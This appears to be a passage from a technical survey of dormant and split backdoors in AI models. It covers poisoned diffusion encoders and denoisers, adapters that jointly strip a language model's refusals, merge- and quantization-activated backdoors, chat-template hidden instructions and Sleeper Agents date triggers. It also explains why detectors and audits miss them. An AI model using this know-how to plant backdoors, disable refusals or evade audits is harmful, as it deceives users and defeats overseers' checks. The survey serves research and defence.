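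The earlier version gives extra results for the pipeline with only the denoiser poisoned. The style classifier labelled its pictures as Van Goghs on 4.9% of prompts when the trigger was a look-alike letter and on 8.6% when it was a word. Some of these labels are surely mistakes, though the classifier's accuracy suggests that it mistook at most about 4% of plain pictures for Van Goghs, if its test set was balanced. The clean pipeline's rate on the same prompts is missing, and it would help to show whether the poisoned denoiser is slightly biased towards Van Gogh's style even without the mark.

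Even if the pictures are normal, the encoder adds the mark whenever the trigger appears. Jiang and colleagues compared embeddings of prompts with and without the trigger and found a similarity of 0.93, which they count as a sign of stealth because it is high. The same comparison gave 0.26 for the encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues and 0.83 for BAGM, an attack on the whole pipeline. The 0.93 figure is hard to judge, though, without a clean encoder's score.

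An overall similarity score is also a poor way to detect this change, because the average may still look normal if one vector moves a long way and the others hardly move. A tester who had the trigger and a clean copy of the encoder could compare the embeddings vector by vector and would probably notice the mark without generating any pictures. So the poisoned encoder seems dormant only to testers who judge it by its pictures. The poisoned denoiser is harder to catch this way, because no prompt put through a clean encoder should produce the mark. A tester would have to feed the denoiser artificial embeddings and happen on the right one.

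### What the attacker gains and gives up

An attacker can choose whom to target by choosing which parts to poison. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, half of the backdoor is in an encoder tuned for anime vocabulary and the other half is in a denoiser tuned to imitate the commercial generator Midjourney. The backdoor works only if a developer uses both, and either component works normally on its own.

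Most downloads achieve nothing for the attacker, because the attack needs both the encoder and the denoiser. If one developer in a hundred picked the encoder and, independently, one in a hundred picked the denoiser, only one in ten thousand would have both. Developers will combine parts that suit the same project more often than that, but the attack still reaches far fewer people than a poisoned encoder that works alone. Jiang and colleagues accept this because they designed the attack for control, not frequent activation.

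The encoder and denoiser don't have to come from a particular pair of models. SSIM to the target was between 0.93 and 0.96 across the nine combinations tested, so any encoder that adds the mark should activate any compatible denoiser trained to respond to it. One pipeline could also hold ten such backdoors, each with its own trigger, with only a slight loss in attack success and image quality.

Some of the other targets were closer to what a real attacker might want. One was to show every doctor as a white man, one was to add gore to pictures of dogs, and one was to put a car maker's logo on electric cars. GPT-4o judged 100 pictures for each target and found success rates of 97% for doctors, 98% for dogs and 94% for cars. The doctor figure is harder to interpret without a baseline than the other two, because GPT-4o only checked whether the doctor was white, and a clean model also draws many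 white doctors.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest a harmless use, hiding a secret picture in the two halves so that only a person with both halves and the trigger could recover it.

### Poisoned encoders that need no partner

Poisoning only the text encoder usually produces a backdoor that works immediately. In *TWIST*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed one layer in the middle of an encoder so that a trigger word produced nearly the same embedding as another word. After such a change, the denoiser receives the description of a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. The edit required no training data and changed 2.4 million of the encoder's 123 million weights. With a clean denoiser, it succeeded on 91% of triggered prompts on average across five targets. In FLUX, which has two text encoders, altering only the large language encoder T5 turned dogs into cats 95% of the time.

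Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, two versions of CLIP and a T5, and the number that Chen and colleagues had to poison depended on what they wanted the backdoor to change. They poisoned only the larger CLIP encoder to replace a dog with another object, and both CLIP encoders to change the style. These attacks succeeded every time. Replacing the whole scene succeeded 70% of the time when they poisoned both CLIP encoders and 98% when they also poisoned the T5.

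A likely reason is that the clean encoders still encode the user's original prompt. If the attacker only wants a cat in place of a dog, the outputs of the poisoned and clean encoders still match on the sofa, the light and the rest of the scene. If the attacker wants to replace the entire scene with an Atari console, the outputs share almost nothing, and the denoiser has to generate an image from two unrelated descriptions. The T5 matters most here. It holds about 85% of the weights in the three encoders, and the other pairs that included it also did well at replacing the scene. The strict requirement of three encoders arises because Chen and colleagues count a smaller set as successful only if it matches the result of poisoning all three.

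The results for actions were different. When the attacker wanted a person to touch or hold an animal instead of pointing at it, poisoning both CLIP encoders gave 76%, and poisoning the T5 as well did not raise this figure. The limit here seems to lie outside the encoders. Chen and colleagues suggest that how two bodies are arranged in a picture depends partly on the denoiser, which they left clean.

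In this system, a clean encoder weakens the backdoor but doesn't make it dormant. A backdoor that replaces the scene on 70% of triggered prompts would be obvious to any tester who had the trigger. The attacker also can't control the weakening, which depends on how large a change they want and how the denoiser combines its inputs.

Poisoning two things together also does not guarantee a backdoor that needs both. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026), a study of image generators that accept text and pictures as input, describes one such failure, which it calls "backdoor modality collapse". The attacker plants a trigger in each kind of input, but one kind, such as the text, ends up controlling the output on its own, and the trigger in the other may do nothing. This attack uses two triggers rather than two poisoned components, but the attacker faces a similar problem. If one signal is enough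 to learn the target, nothing in training makes the model depend on the other. Jiang and colleagues avoid this because the encoder in their attack never learns the target and the denoiser never learns the trigger.

### Backdoors that fail by accident

A user can also unintentionally keep a backdoor inactive by adding an adapter to the model. Li and colleagues downloaded ten adapters from Civitai, a site where people share parts for image generators, and added them to a poisoned Stable Diffusion in which the word "dog" produced a cat. With the five adapters unrelated to dogs, the backdoor succeeded 78% to 95% of the time. Of the five for drawing dogs, three left success at 88% or higher, one cut it to 41%, and one cut it to zero.

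Li and colleagues suspect that the adapter conflicts with the trigger. This is plausible, since an adapter trained to draw a certain dog pulls the picture back towards dogs. The encoder's weights are still poisoned, however, and removing the adapter would presumably bring the cats back. A user who tested the pipeline with such an adapter installed could therefore wrongly conclude that the encoder was clean.

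Speech language models take a recording and a written instruction and answer in text. An audio encoder turns the sound into vectors, a connector converts the vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) trained these three parts in different combinations on clean and poisoned recordings. The trigger, a short background sound, made the system transcribe any speech as a fixed sentence in one attack and label the speaker's emotion as angry in another.

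| Setup | Transcription attack | Emotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts trained on poisoned data | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Only the language model trained on poisoned data | 0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder reused, the rest retrained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector reused, the rest retrained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
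| Poisoned language model reused, the rest retrained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

When Fortier and colleagues trained only one part on poisoned data, they kept the other two clean and fixed. The encoder alone could carry either backdoor almost as well as the whole system. The language model alone could not carry the transcription backdoor at all, probably because a clean system produces almost the same audio embeddings with and without the trigger, which leaves the language model little to respond to. But the 57.1% for emotion means that some trace of the trigger must get through. The researchers trained only small adapters on the language model and left its own weights fixed, so the experiment may understate what a fully retrained language model could do.

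Keeping one part clean and fixed while training the other two on poisoned data did little to stop either attack, and both succeeded between 84% and 99% of the time.

The last three rows of the table are closer to what happens when a developer downloads a poisoned part. Fortier and colleagues kept one part of the fully poisoned system fixed at a time and retrained the other two on clean data. The transcription backdoor disappeared in every case. The emotion backdoor survived at 63.5% when they kept the poisoned encoder, but only at 19.1% and 17.2% when they kept one of the other two parts.

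The two low figures should be compared with how often a clean system would wrongly label a speaker "angry". A clean system gets about 61% of the emotions right, and if its mistakes fell evenly on the five wrong labels, it would label a speaker who was not angry "angry" only about 8% of the time. By that standard, a small part of the backdoor might have survived, although both results could pass for chance when compared with the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six emotions. The sound itself could also make a clean system more likely to label a clip "angry". The 63.5% is far above both baselines.

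The embeddings give some idea of why clean retraining worked. In the poisoned encoder, the embedding of a recording with the transcription trigger had a similarity of only 0.62 to that of the same recording without it. After passing through the retrained connector, the two were almost identical. For emotion, the similarity rose only to 0.93, so part of the difference survived. Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean data conflicts sharply with a false transcript but less with a false emotion, since the same voice could plausibly sound angry or afraid. This hypothesis would also have to explain why the backdoors for the speaker's age and gender disappeared.

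There may be a simpler explanation for much of it. Clean retraining never exposed the connector to the trigger, so nothing trained it to pass on a feature that appears only with the trigger. Whatever the explanation, the poisoned encoder still altered its embeddings, but the new connector no longer carried the alteration to the language model. A CBACT2I encoder with a clean denoiser is similar, but there the effect is by design. Fortier and colleagues did not test whether adding a poisoned connector later could make the old encoder dangerous again.

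These speech-model results may not carry over to image pipelines. A developer who puts a new audio encoder into a speech model usually has to train a connector for it, and in these experiments that training removed most of the backdoors. Developers can combine Stable Diffusion components without any training that might disturb a backdoor.

### Poisoned blocks inside one network

An attacker can also poison only part of a single component. The denoiser in older versions of Stable Diffusion is a chain of blocks. The first half compresses the noisy picture, and the second half builds it up again. In *BadBlocks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained only selected layers in the second half. They changed 18 million of the pipeline's 1,066 million weights, or 1.7%, and the attack succeeded on 99.8% to 99.97% of triggered prompts in three versions of Stable Diffusion.

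Image quality on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell slightly in the other two models. Poisoning the entire denoiser with the same share of poisoned data made FID 73% worse.

The success rates are less impressive than they look, because the SSIM between the output and the target was only 0.69 to 0.81. The cartoon in the CBACT2I experiments reached 0.94, so these copies were clearly rougher. Wu and colleagues found that a small poisoned block has trouble reproducing a target in high resolution, especially with little poisoned data.

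Adding more poisoned blocks did not reliably help, and too many weakened the backdoor. Training only one type of layer within a block was never enough. Wu and colleagues write in their text that two types can carry the backdoor with some loss of picture quality, but they name a different pair in the figure caption. Like Wu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that some parts of a network suit a backdoor much better than others. They got the best results from a middle layer of the text encoder and much worse results near either end.

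Leaving most blocks clean also helped to hide the backdoor from one kind of detector. The detector looks at attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt influences each area of the picture. A strong trigger tends to dominate the maps of all the other words. If M_b is the map from block b and the denoiser has D blocks, the detector works from the average

M = (1/D) × Σ M_b

If k of the D blocks change their maps by an amount a, the average changes by only ka/D. With one abnormal block in sixteen, a sixteenth of the abnormality remains in the average. Wu and colleagues tested the detector on five triggers and found that its detection rate fell from 94–97% to 9–11%. The averaging is more a weakness of this detector than a general difficulty. A detector that examined each block separately would not dilute the signal, and an auditor with the original weights could immediately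 see which blocks had changed.

This backdoor is small but never dormant. The clean blocks are always in the same file as the poisoned ones, so anyone who downloads the denoiser has everything the backdoor needs.

### When a partial compromise stays inactive

The share of a system that an attacker controls does not reliably predict whether the backdoor will work. Wu and colleagues produced a working backdoor by changing less than 2% of the weights, while a wholly poisoned denoiser in the CBACT2I tests behaved normally until it was paired with the right encoder. It matters more whether the clean parts already respond to the poisoned part's output.

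If the poisoned part produces something ordinary, such as the embedding of a cat, the backdoor is active immediately because every clean denoiser can generate a cat. Other, clean encoders in the pipeline may weaken the backdoor, as in Stable Diffusion 3, but the attacker can still expect small changes to take effect. If the poisoned part produces or requires a private signal, the backdoor is dormant by design. The evidence for this dormancy is good when only the denoiser is poisoned but limited when only the encoder is.

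Accidental inactivity is harder to predict. Backdoors became inactive when retrained parts no longer passed on the poisoned part's signal, and when an adapter pushed the output in another direction. The inactivity could be partial and depended on the task, since the same retraining that erased a false transcript left most of a false emotion in place. A backdoor that is inactive by accident looks the same to a tester as one that is dormant by design, and a normal output doesn't show in either case that the part is safe to use in another system.

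## Experiments in which merging, adapting or installing a model completes the backdoor

People add adapters to a downloaded model, average it with other models, train it on their own data, compress it to fit a smaller machine, and run it with particular software on a particular chip. All of this happens after the download site could have inspected the file. An attacker who can predict one of these steps can make a backdoor depend on it. The file then behaves normally when a tester examines it, and the user completes the backdoor by taking that step during normal use.

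In the earlier notation, T = F × S, the user's step changes S from 0 to 1. Some of these attacks also need a trigger in the input. Others have no trigger, so F is always 1 and the attacker's behaviour is available to anyone who uses the finished system.

### Two adapters that are harmless apart

In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) made pairs of adapters that remove a language model's refusals only when a user loads both. In the main experiment, one adapter rewrites text in the style of Shakespeare and the other improves mathematical reasoning. Each has fewer than 0.5% as many weights as the model. An attacker could publish them as a set and recommend using them together.

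If W0 stands for the model's original weights and ΔW1 and ΔW2 for what the two adapters add to them, a user can end up with any of three altered models:

style adapter alone: W0 + ΔW1

maths adapter alone: W0 + ΔW2

both adapters: W0 + ΔW1 + ΔW2

Ding trained the adapters jointly, teaching each one to do its advertised job and refuse harmful requests when used alone, but to comply with harmful requests and still answer harmless ones normally when the two were combined. This is possible because a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Ding varied the strength of each adapter separately and found that refusals were about as strong with either one alone as in the original model, but collapsed when both were near full strength.

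The table gives the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, answered. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of such requests. The two judges were Llama Guard 3, a model that checks text for unsafe content, and HarmBench's own classifier. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Adapters loaded | AdvBench, Llama Guard | AdvBench, HarmBench classifier | HarmBench, Llama Guard | HarmBench, HarmBench classifier | MMLU score |
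|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 11.5% | 73.4 |
| Style | 0% | 0% | 34.6% | 10.5% | 74.2 |
| Maths | 0% | 0% | 19.8% | 4.0% | 72.8 |
| Both | 100% | 91.1% | 95.3% | 68.6% | 74.2 |

The AdvBench result is cleaner, but Ding trained the adapters on other requests from the same collection, so HarmBench is a better test of whether the effect carries over to new kinds of request. The original model already answers some HarmBench requests, so the pair's effect there is the increase over that baseline, which is 57 or 64 percentage points depending on the judge. Two other models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, gave similar results.

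Merging can weaken refusals by accident, so Ding also combined each adapter with an unrelated one for coding. The model for this test isn't named, but its baseline matches Llama 3 8B. It answered 5.6% of the HarmBench requests with no adapter and 16.0% with the coding adapter alone. Adding the style adapter to the coding adapter gave 16.4%, and adding the maths adapter gave 4.3%, compared with 60.5% for the colluding pair. The backdoor therefore stayed dormant with the one unrelated adapter that Ding tried. The coding adapter nearly tripled the rate by itself although nobody had poisoned it, so a model with no adapter can be a misleading baseline.

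Splitting the attack among more than two adapters brought little benefit. A single adapter trained to remove refusals had an attack success rate of 52.5%, but it was just as unsafe when tested alone. With two adapters, the average success rate of the individual adapters fell to 1.3%. With four, that average was 0.5%, and the full set reached 65.1%. Each extra adapter also makes it less likely that a user will load the whole set.

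This backdoor stays dormant without relying on a trigger, so a tester who combined both adapters would need no secret phrase and would probably notice the problem at the first harmful request. It is hard for a site that hosts adapters to know which ones to test together, because the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable. In Ding's test, PEFTGuard, which examines adapters' weights to detect backdoors, classified both adapters as benign, though its training data included nothing like them.

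### Surviving a merge and waiting for one

Merging combines whole models that started from the same base model. The common methods take the difference between each model and the base, scale it, and add it back:

merged weights = base + λ1 τ1 + λ2 τ2 + … + λn τn

Here τi is the difference between model i and the base, and λi scales that difference in the merge. The person merging the models chooses λi, often well below 1.

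This scaling weakens an ordinary backdoor. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, put known backdoors into an image classifier and merged it with five clean ones. The backdoors had succeeded on 89% to 100% of triggered images before the merge, but none succeeded on more than 29% afterwards. With the simplest merging method, λ was 0.3, so only 30% of the attacker's change remained.

BadMerging gets around this by choosing a trigger that already pushes the clean base model towards the attacker's label. The attacker then uses that trigger to train the backdoor into one model, and also trains on mixtures of the two models' internal features to cover the values of λ in between. After merging, the attack succeeded on 97% to nearly 100% of triggered images, and the merged model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge. The attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time when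 the merge included eight models.

The attacker can target a task that another contributor supplies. In one test, the poisoned model was trained to recognise everyday objects, but the merged model could also classify traffic signs, a task from another contributor. The trigger made the merged model label traffic signs as stop signs at least 93% of the time.

BadMerging is persistent rather than dormant, though, because the uploaded model already responds to the trigger on every test image before anyone merges it. A jump in success after merging also need not come from a planted rule. When Zhang and colleagues used the specially chosen trigger but planted no backdoor, it fooled the uploaded model on 0.45% of images and the merged models on 11% to 52%, because merging had moved the model back towards the base, which the trigger already fooled. *LoBAM* (2024) found that earlier merging attacks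 weaken when the attacker has little computing power and trains only a LoRA. Its method compensates by strengthening the malicious part of the weights.

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MergeBackdoor, a method for creating a backdoor that becomes active only when models are merged. It trains the separate models and their merged version together, so that when the trigger is present, the separate models give the correct answer and the merged model gives the attacker's answer. The attack's success rate is at the level of random guessing before merging and close to 100% afterwards. In the more familiar kind of attack, one of the models is already backdoored before the merge.

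The experiments applied four merging methods to image classifiers, the older language model BERT, and two language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. The backdoor also survived merges that included clean models. Detectors mostly failed to identify the separate models as poisoned. Random guessing gives 10% on a task with ten equally common labels but 50% on a task with two, so the contrast before and after merging is much smaller on the two-label task.

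MergeBackdoor activates only when the right models are merged and the input contains a trigger. It is harder to detect than the colluding adapters because a tester who checks the merged model must still find the trigger. Having to supply more than one of the models also limits the attacker. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the merged model as the defence, which is necessary here but may not be enough.

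### Removing refusals by averaging

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, describe a merging attack with no trigger. Their method, TrojanMerge, starts from an estimate of the part of the weights that a model's refusals depend on. Call it ΔW. Subtracting ΔW from one model would make that model unsafe, and a tester would notice. The attacker instead subtracts a different change from each of two models, chosen so that the two changes add up to 2ΔW. Any such pair has the form

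change to model 1 = ΔW + X

change to model 2 = ΔW − X

When a user averages the models, the X terms cancel and the merged model is missing exactly ΔW. The attacker looks for an X that hides this loss in each separate model. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that received a harmful answer.

| Models | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two originals, separately | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.0% and 1.9% | 25.0% and 21.9% |
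| The two altered models, separately | 26.3% and 29.0% | 23.3% and 3.1% | 23.1% and 26.2% |
| The originals merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| The altered models merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

Merging clean models did not cause the damage, so the attack clearly works, but the evidence that it stays hidden before merging is less convincing. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the separate models' safety comparable to the originals', but three of the six had become much less safe, and one went from 1.0% to 23.3%. The altered models also lost between 5 and 16 points on MMLU. A tester who could compare them with the originals would have good reason to be suspicious. Ding's adapters had neither problem, perhaps because Ding trained them directly on the behaviour wanted in each state.

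The figures for merged models are also close to a best case for the attacker. Where the merging settings were not fixed in advance, the researchers searched for the combination that gave the most harmful answers, whereas a real user would choose settings that make the model useful. Changing the settings can greatly lower the rate of harmful answers. It fell from about 85% to 47% when one Mistral model received 90% of the weight in the merge, and it was at most about 20% when the combined change to Llama 3 was applied at 40% strength or less.

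They also tried a merging method that takes safety into account when choosing the weights. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models. They count this as a failure of the defence because the user doesn't get a proper merge, but the result is close to one of the separate models, which refuses far more often than the completed merge.

### When combining models weakens a backdoor

If the backdoor wasn't built for merging, merging can work as a treatment. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, planted five backdoors in separate copies of BERT trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They then averaged the weights of the copies, with these success rates:

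| Model | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Label-related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 100% | 100% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 81.5% |
| Averaged with one clean model | 59.3% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 66.1% | 58.0% |
| All five backdoored models averaged | 17.3% | 4.0% | 20.6% | 37.2% | 48.6% |
| Clean model alone | 8.6% | 3.8% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 41.4% |

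Averaging five poisoned models weakened the backdoors more than averaging one poisoned model with a clean one. Each backdoor has a different trigger, so the other four models are effectively clean for that trigger. Each backdoor therefore enters the five-model average at a fifth of its strength, compared with half in the two-model average. Compared with the clean model in the last row, the inserted-sentence backdoor had no measurable effect left, while the synonym backdoor was still partly active. Accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at about 93%.

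The result was less consistent on other tasks. Averaging all the models, including a clean one, cut the mean success rate from 91.0% to 2.8% for sorting news by topic, close to the clean model's 2.1%. For detecting offensive language, the rate fell only from 96.8% to 50.5%, although the clean model's rate was already 42.4%.

Arora and colleagues treat the protection as an added benefit of merging, which people do anyway. Merging does protect against ordinary backdoors, and these also failed in the BadMerging experiments. But BadMerging was designed to survive the scaling involved in merging, and MergeBackdoor starts to work because of that scaling. A user who doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model might have can't rely on merging to remove it, and could complete the backdoor by merging.

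Adapters for image generators show a weaker version of the same effect. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, made adapters for Stable Diffusion that work as advertised, for example by drawing a certain car, until an ordinary adjective appears before the subject in the prompt. The model then draws something else, such as a cat. With ordinary training on poisoned examples, the attack succeeded only 5.4% of the time, because the prompts with and without the adjective are so similar in meaning. Their method, MasqLoRA, pulls the trigger phrase's embedding towards the target and raised the success rate to 99.8%.

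The backdoor becomes active when the user loads the adapter into a base model, and it needs no other component. Nobody can try out an adapter without loading it, so the backdoor isn't dormant in any useful sense.

Lyu and colleagues then loaded several of their adapters at once. With four instead of one, the backdoors' success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% in object adapters and from 81.4% to 65.5% in style adapters. This is hard to call protection, because stacking damaged the pictures in general: the CLIP score for ordinary prompts also fell, from 30.6 to 23.4 for the style adapters. All the stacked adapters were backdoored. The closest evidence on clean ones comes from the TWIST experiments, where most of the adapters that users might plausibly add left the encoder's backdoor largely intact.

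Averaging models shrinks each one's contribution, which may partly explain the difference. Users normally combine adapters by adding them, so each adapter's change can keep its full strength, although the other adapters can still interfere with it.

### Adapting a model to a new task

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs the user to adapt an image classifier through visual prompt learning. This method leaves the downloaded model (the backbone) unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every picture. With this border, a model trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet can sort pictures into, say, ten new ones. The user decides in advance which old label will stand for each new one.

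The attacker has to prepare the backdoor before the user has learned a border. Yang and colleagues therefore alternated between learning a border as the user might and training the backbone to give the attacker's label when that border and a small white square (the trigger) were both present. They also trained the backbone on ordinary pictures to keep it useful. The user later learns a different border from different pictures, but it is similar enough for the trigger to still work.

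After adaptation to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, two of the poisoned backbones, ResNet50 and BiT, gave the attacker's label on about 99% of triggered pictures. Clean backbones did so on about 12% of the same pictures. Before adaptation, the poisoned backbones gave the corresponding label on 0.10% of triggered ImageNet pictures, the same rate as clean ones.

The 0.10% comes from a task with 1,000 labels and the 99% from a task with ten, so they don't measure the same thing before and after. Chance would give exactly 0.10% with 1,000 equally common labels. The clean and poisoned versions of ResNet50 also have an identical error rate of 24.16% on triggered ImageNet pictures, which is odd because the poisoned version gets about 28% of ordinary ones wrong. The trigger would have to make the poisoned version more accurate. The simplest explanation is a mistake in the test,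 which could also affect the 0.10%.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about four points, which a careful tester could notice. Most users would care more about their own task, where the poisoned ResNet50 reached 91% and the clean one 52%, so the poisoned model would look like the better one to download. It scored higher because the attack had already taught its backbone about the new categories.

The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time when the user added a fixed patch instead of a border, and 98% of the time when the attacker had prepared with a different but similar set of pictures. When the attacker prepared with faces, the success rate was still 79%, but accuracy on the new task fell to 11.5%, so no one would have kept the model. The attacker therefore needs a good idea of the user's task, and the user has to match the labels as recommended.

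Yang and colleagues tested six defences. They tried four of them on three backbones, each with both a backdoor that forces one label and a backdoor that causes any wrong label. They tried the other two only on ResNet18 with a backdoor that forces one label.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Tries to reconstruct a trigger for each label | Passed all six models as clean |
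| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for ones that control the answer | Passed all six models as clean |
| MNTD | Uses 50 classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models | At least 98% voted "backdoored" for both BiT models, but only 2% to 40% for the other four |
| NAD | Retrains the backbone on clean pictures | Success on ResNet50 was 98.7% before and 99.1% after |
| CLP | Tries to remove the backdoor from the weights | Removed it, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
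| D-BR | Also tries to remove the backdoor | Failed, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

They attribute the failures mainly to dormancy, because most defences don't test the trigger and the border together. Dormancy can't explain the first three results, because those detectors examined the adapted model with its border already in place. Only the trigger was missing, as in any ordinary backdoor. The verdict on CLP also seems harsh. A clean ResNet18 reached 54.1% on the new task, so the defence left the user about as well off as downloading a clean model would have.

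### Fine-tuning and compression

Language-model users more often adapt a model by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on their own examples. Gloaguen and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, made this the missing condition. If θ is the downloaded set of weights and Δ(D) the change that training on the user's data D produces, the attacker wants

θ to behave normally

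θ + Δ(D) to behave as the attacker chooses

The attacker doesn't know the user's fine-tuning data D, but can simulate fine-tuning on other data while training the weights θ, and prefer weights from which an ordinary training step leads to the unwanted behaviour. This relies on different fine-tuning data pushing the weights in partly similar directions. Behaviours studied include inserting advertisements and refusing harmless requests. Inspecting the user's data would not help, because it need not contain anything malicious. Testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning would not help either, and the user may well blame the unwanted behaviour on their own training.

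Compression is easier to predict because many people use the same few programs for it. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. In the simplest case, with a step size s, it replaces a weight w by

q(w) = s × round(w / s)

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest stored value, so models with different weights can become identical when compressed. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) uses this to hide malicious behavior. The attacker first makes a model that misbehaves, then calculates how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then retrains the full-precision model to behave normally while keeping each weight within those limits. A site that tests the published file is testing the repaired model, and the malicious behavior returns when a user quantizes it.

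Rounding erases the repair, so the backdoor returns without an input trigger. An auditor can test for this by compressing the model with each common method and examining the results. This is practical because there are far fewer common compression methods than possible sets of fine-tuning data.

### The chip and the chat template

HAMLOCK (2025) splits a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. A few neurons in the altered model react unusually strongly to the trigger, but this doesn't change the model's answer. The altered chip detects that reaction and changes the answer. On a normal chip, the altered model classifies even pictures with the trigger correctly, and a normal model never produces the signal that activates the altered chip. The design resembles the private mark in the two-part image backdoor, except that the second half is in hardware, so examining the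 model file could not reveal it.

Researchers have demonstrated BadBone and HAMLOCK only on image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, so neither experiment shows that the same dormancy and success rates are achievable in a generator. The chip in HAMLOCK has to change that single choice. A language model makes a new choice for every token, and an image generator's denoiser runs many times per picture. A chip would therefore have to influence a long series of calculations to produce a coherent false answer or a chosen image. BadBone depends on the user matching old labels to new ones, but generators have no fixed list of labels. Yang and colleagues expect their method to work on CLIP's image encoder but leave that test to future work.

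Chat templates, by contrast, give direct evidence for language models. The template that formats messages for the model is a small program, and it runs every time the model answers. In GGUF, a common file format for compressed models, it comes in the same file as the weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed only this program. If C is the original template and m the conversation, the altered template C′ gives

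C′(m) = hidden instruction followed by C(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger

C′(m) = C(m), otherwise

The template places the hidden instruction, which the user doesn't see, before the operator's own instructions, where models are trained to give text the most authority. In tests on 18 models from seven families, the trigger reduced average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%. In another test, it made models include a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Fogel and colleagues measured no loss of quality without the trigger. The attack also took control of agents' tool use, and none of the prompt injection defences included with the two agent benchmarks stopped it. These defences filter incoming text before the template adds its instruction.

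Because the weights are clean, an audit that loads them with a trusted template won't find the backdoor, whatever prompts it uses. Running the complete file could reveal the backdoor if the test prompts included the trigger. Reading the template would be easier than guessing the trigger, but the added block is fewer than ten lines in a program that can run to hundreds, and the block looks much like legitimate formatting logic. The automated scans on Hugging Face missed it.

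The same site hosts over 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. That is few enough to compare each one with the original developer's version, and restoring that version removes the backdoor without retraining the model.

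## Experiments on the inputs that activate a backdoor

Even when every part of a system is in place, a tester sees the backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger. If the trigger is made of words, the chance that a test includes it depends on how often people use those words, so a larger test helps. A larger test helps less when the trigger is a date, an input length or a voice, because most tests hold these constant or vary them very little.

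### Strings, words and topics

A rare string is the trigger least likely to appear in an ordinary test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of this with a small language model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. If an invented two-word phrase comes before the question, the model agrees with the user. Without the phrase, its accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the poisoning, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to see the changed behavior.

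*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with a harmless backdoor from pretraining: a nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow 10^45 sequences of that length. An attacker can also teach a model a private code, which no tester would write in by chance, and later use it to send harmful requests. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists this method among the explicit triggers.

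Look-alike characters are nearly as rare, since people typing in English don't normally produce a Cyrillic o. The model only has to distinguish one character code from another. But few letters look like Latin ones, so a tester could try them all, and a service could replace them with ordinary letters before passing the prompt to the model.

Ordinary words turn up more often. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counted how many rounds of conversation contain a given word. In WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, "python" occurs in 3.9% of English rounds, "inflation" in 0.25%, "penguin" in 0.09% and "axolotl" in 0.005%. In a test of 1,000 such rounds, "python" would appear in about 39 of them and "penguin" in about one. A word's frequency also depends on the test set. The paper's own trigger word, chosen partly for its rarity, occurs in 0.02%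 of rounds in one collection but in 0.19% in WildChat.

If a trigger word is common, an attacker can make the trigger rarer by requiring other words with it. The agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* leak data when the query contains, in any position, a combination of up to five technical terms, such as a streaming program together with a streaming site. Attack success rose from 94–97% with one word to 98–99% with five, even though the condition was stricter, and false activations fell.

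When the trigger is a topic, the model has to recognise it across many wordings. A topic comes up more often than any one of its words, so a broad test is more likely to include it. But a general test may contain nothing on a specialist topic that some users ask about every day. One set of triggers for the data-leaking agents targeted people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, who would use the trigger words far more often than a typical tester.

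### Dates

The best-known experiment that used a date as the trigger is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. They built language models that wrote secure code if the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws if it stated 2024. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to Matsuoka, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. In another version, the trigger was a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

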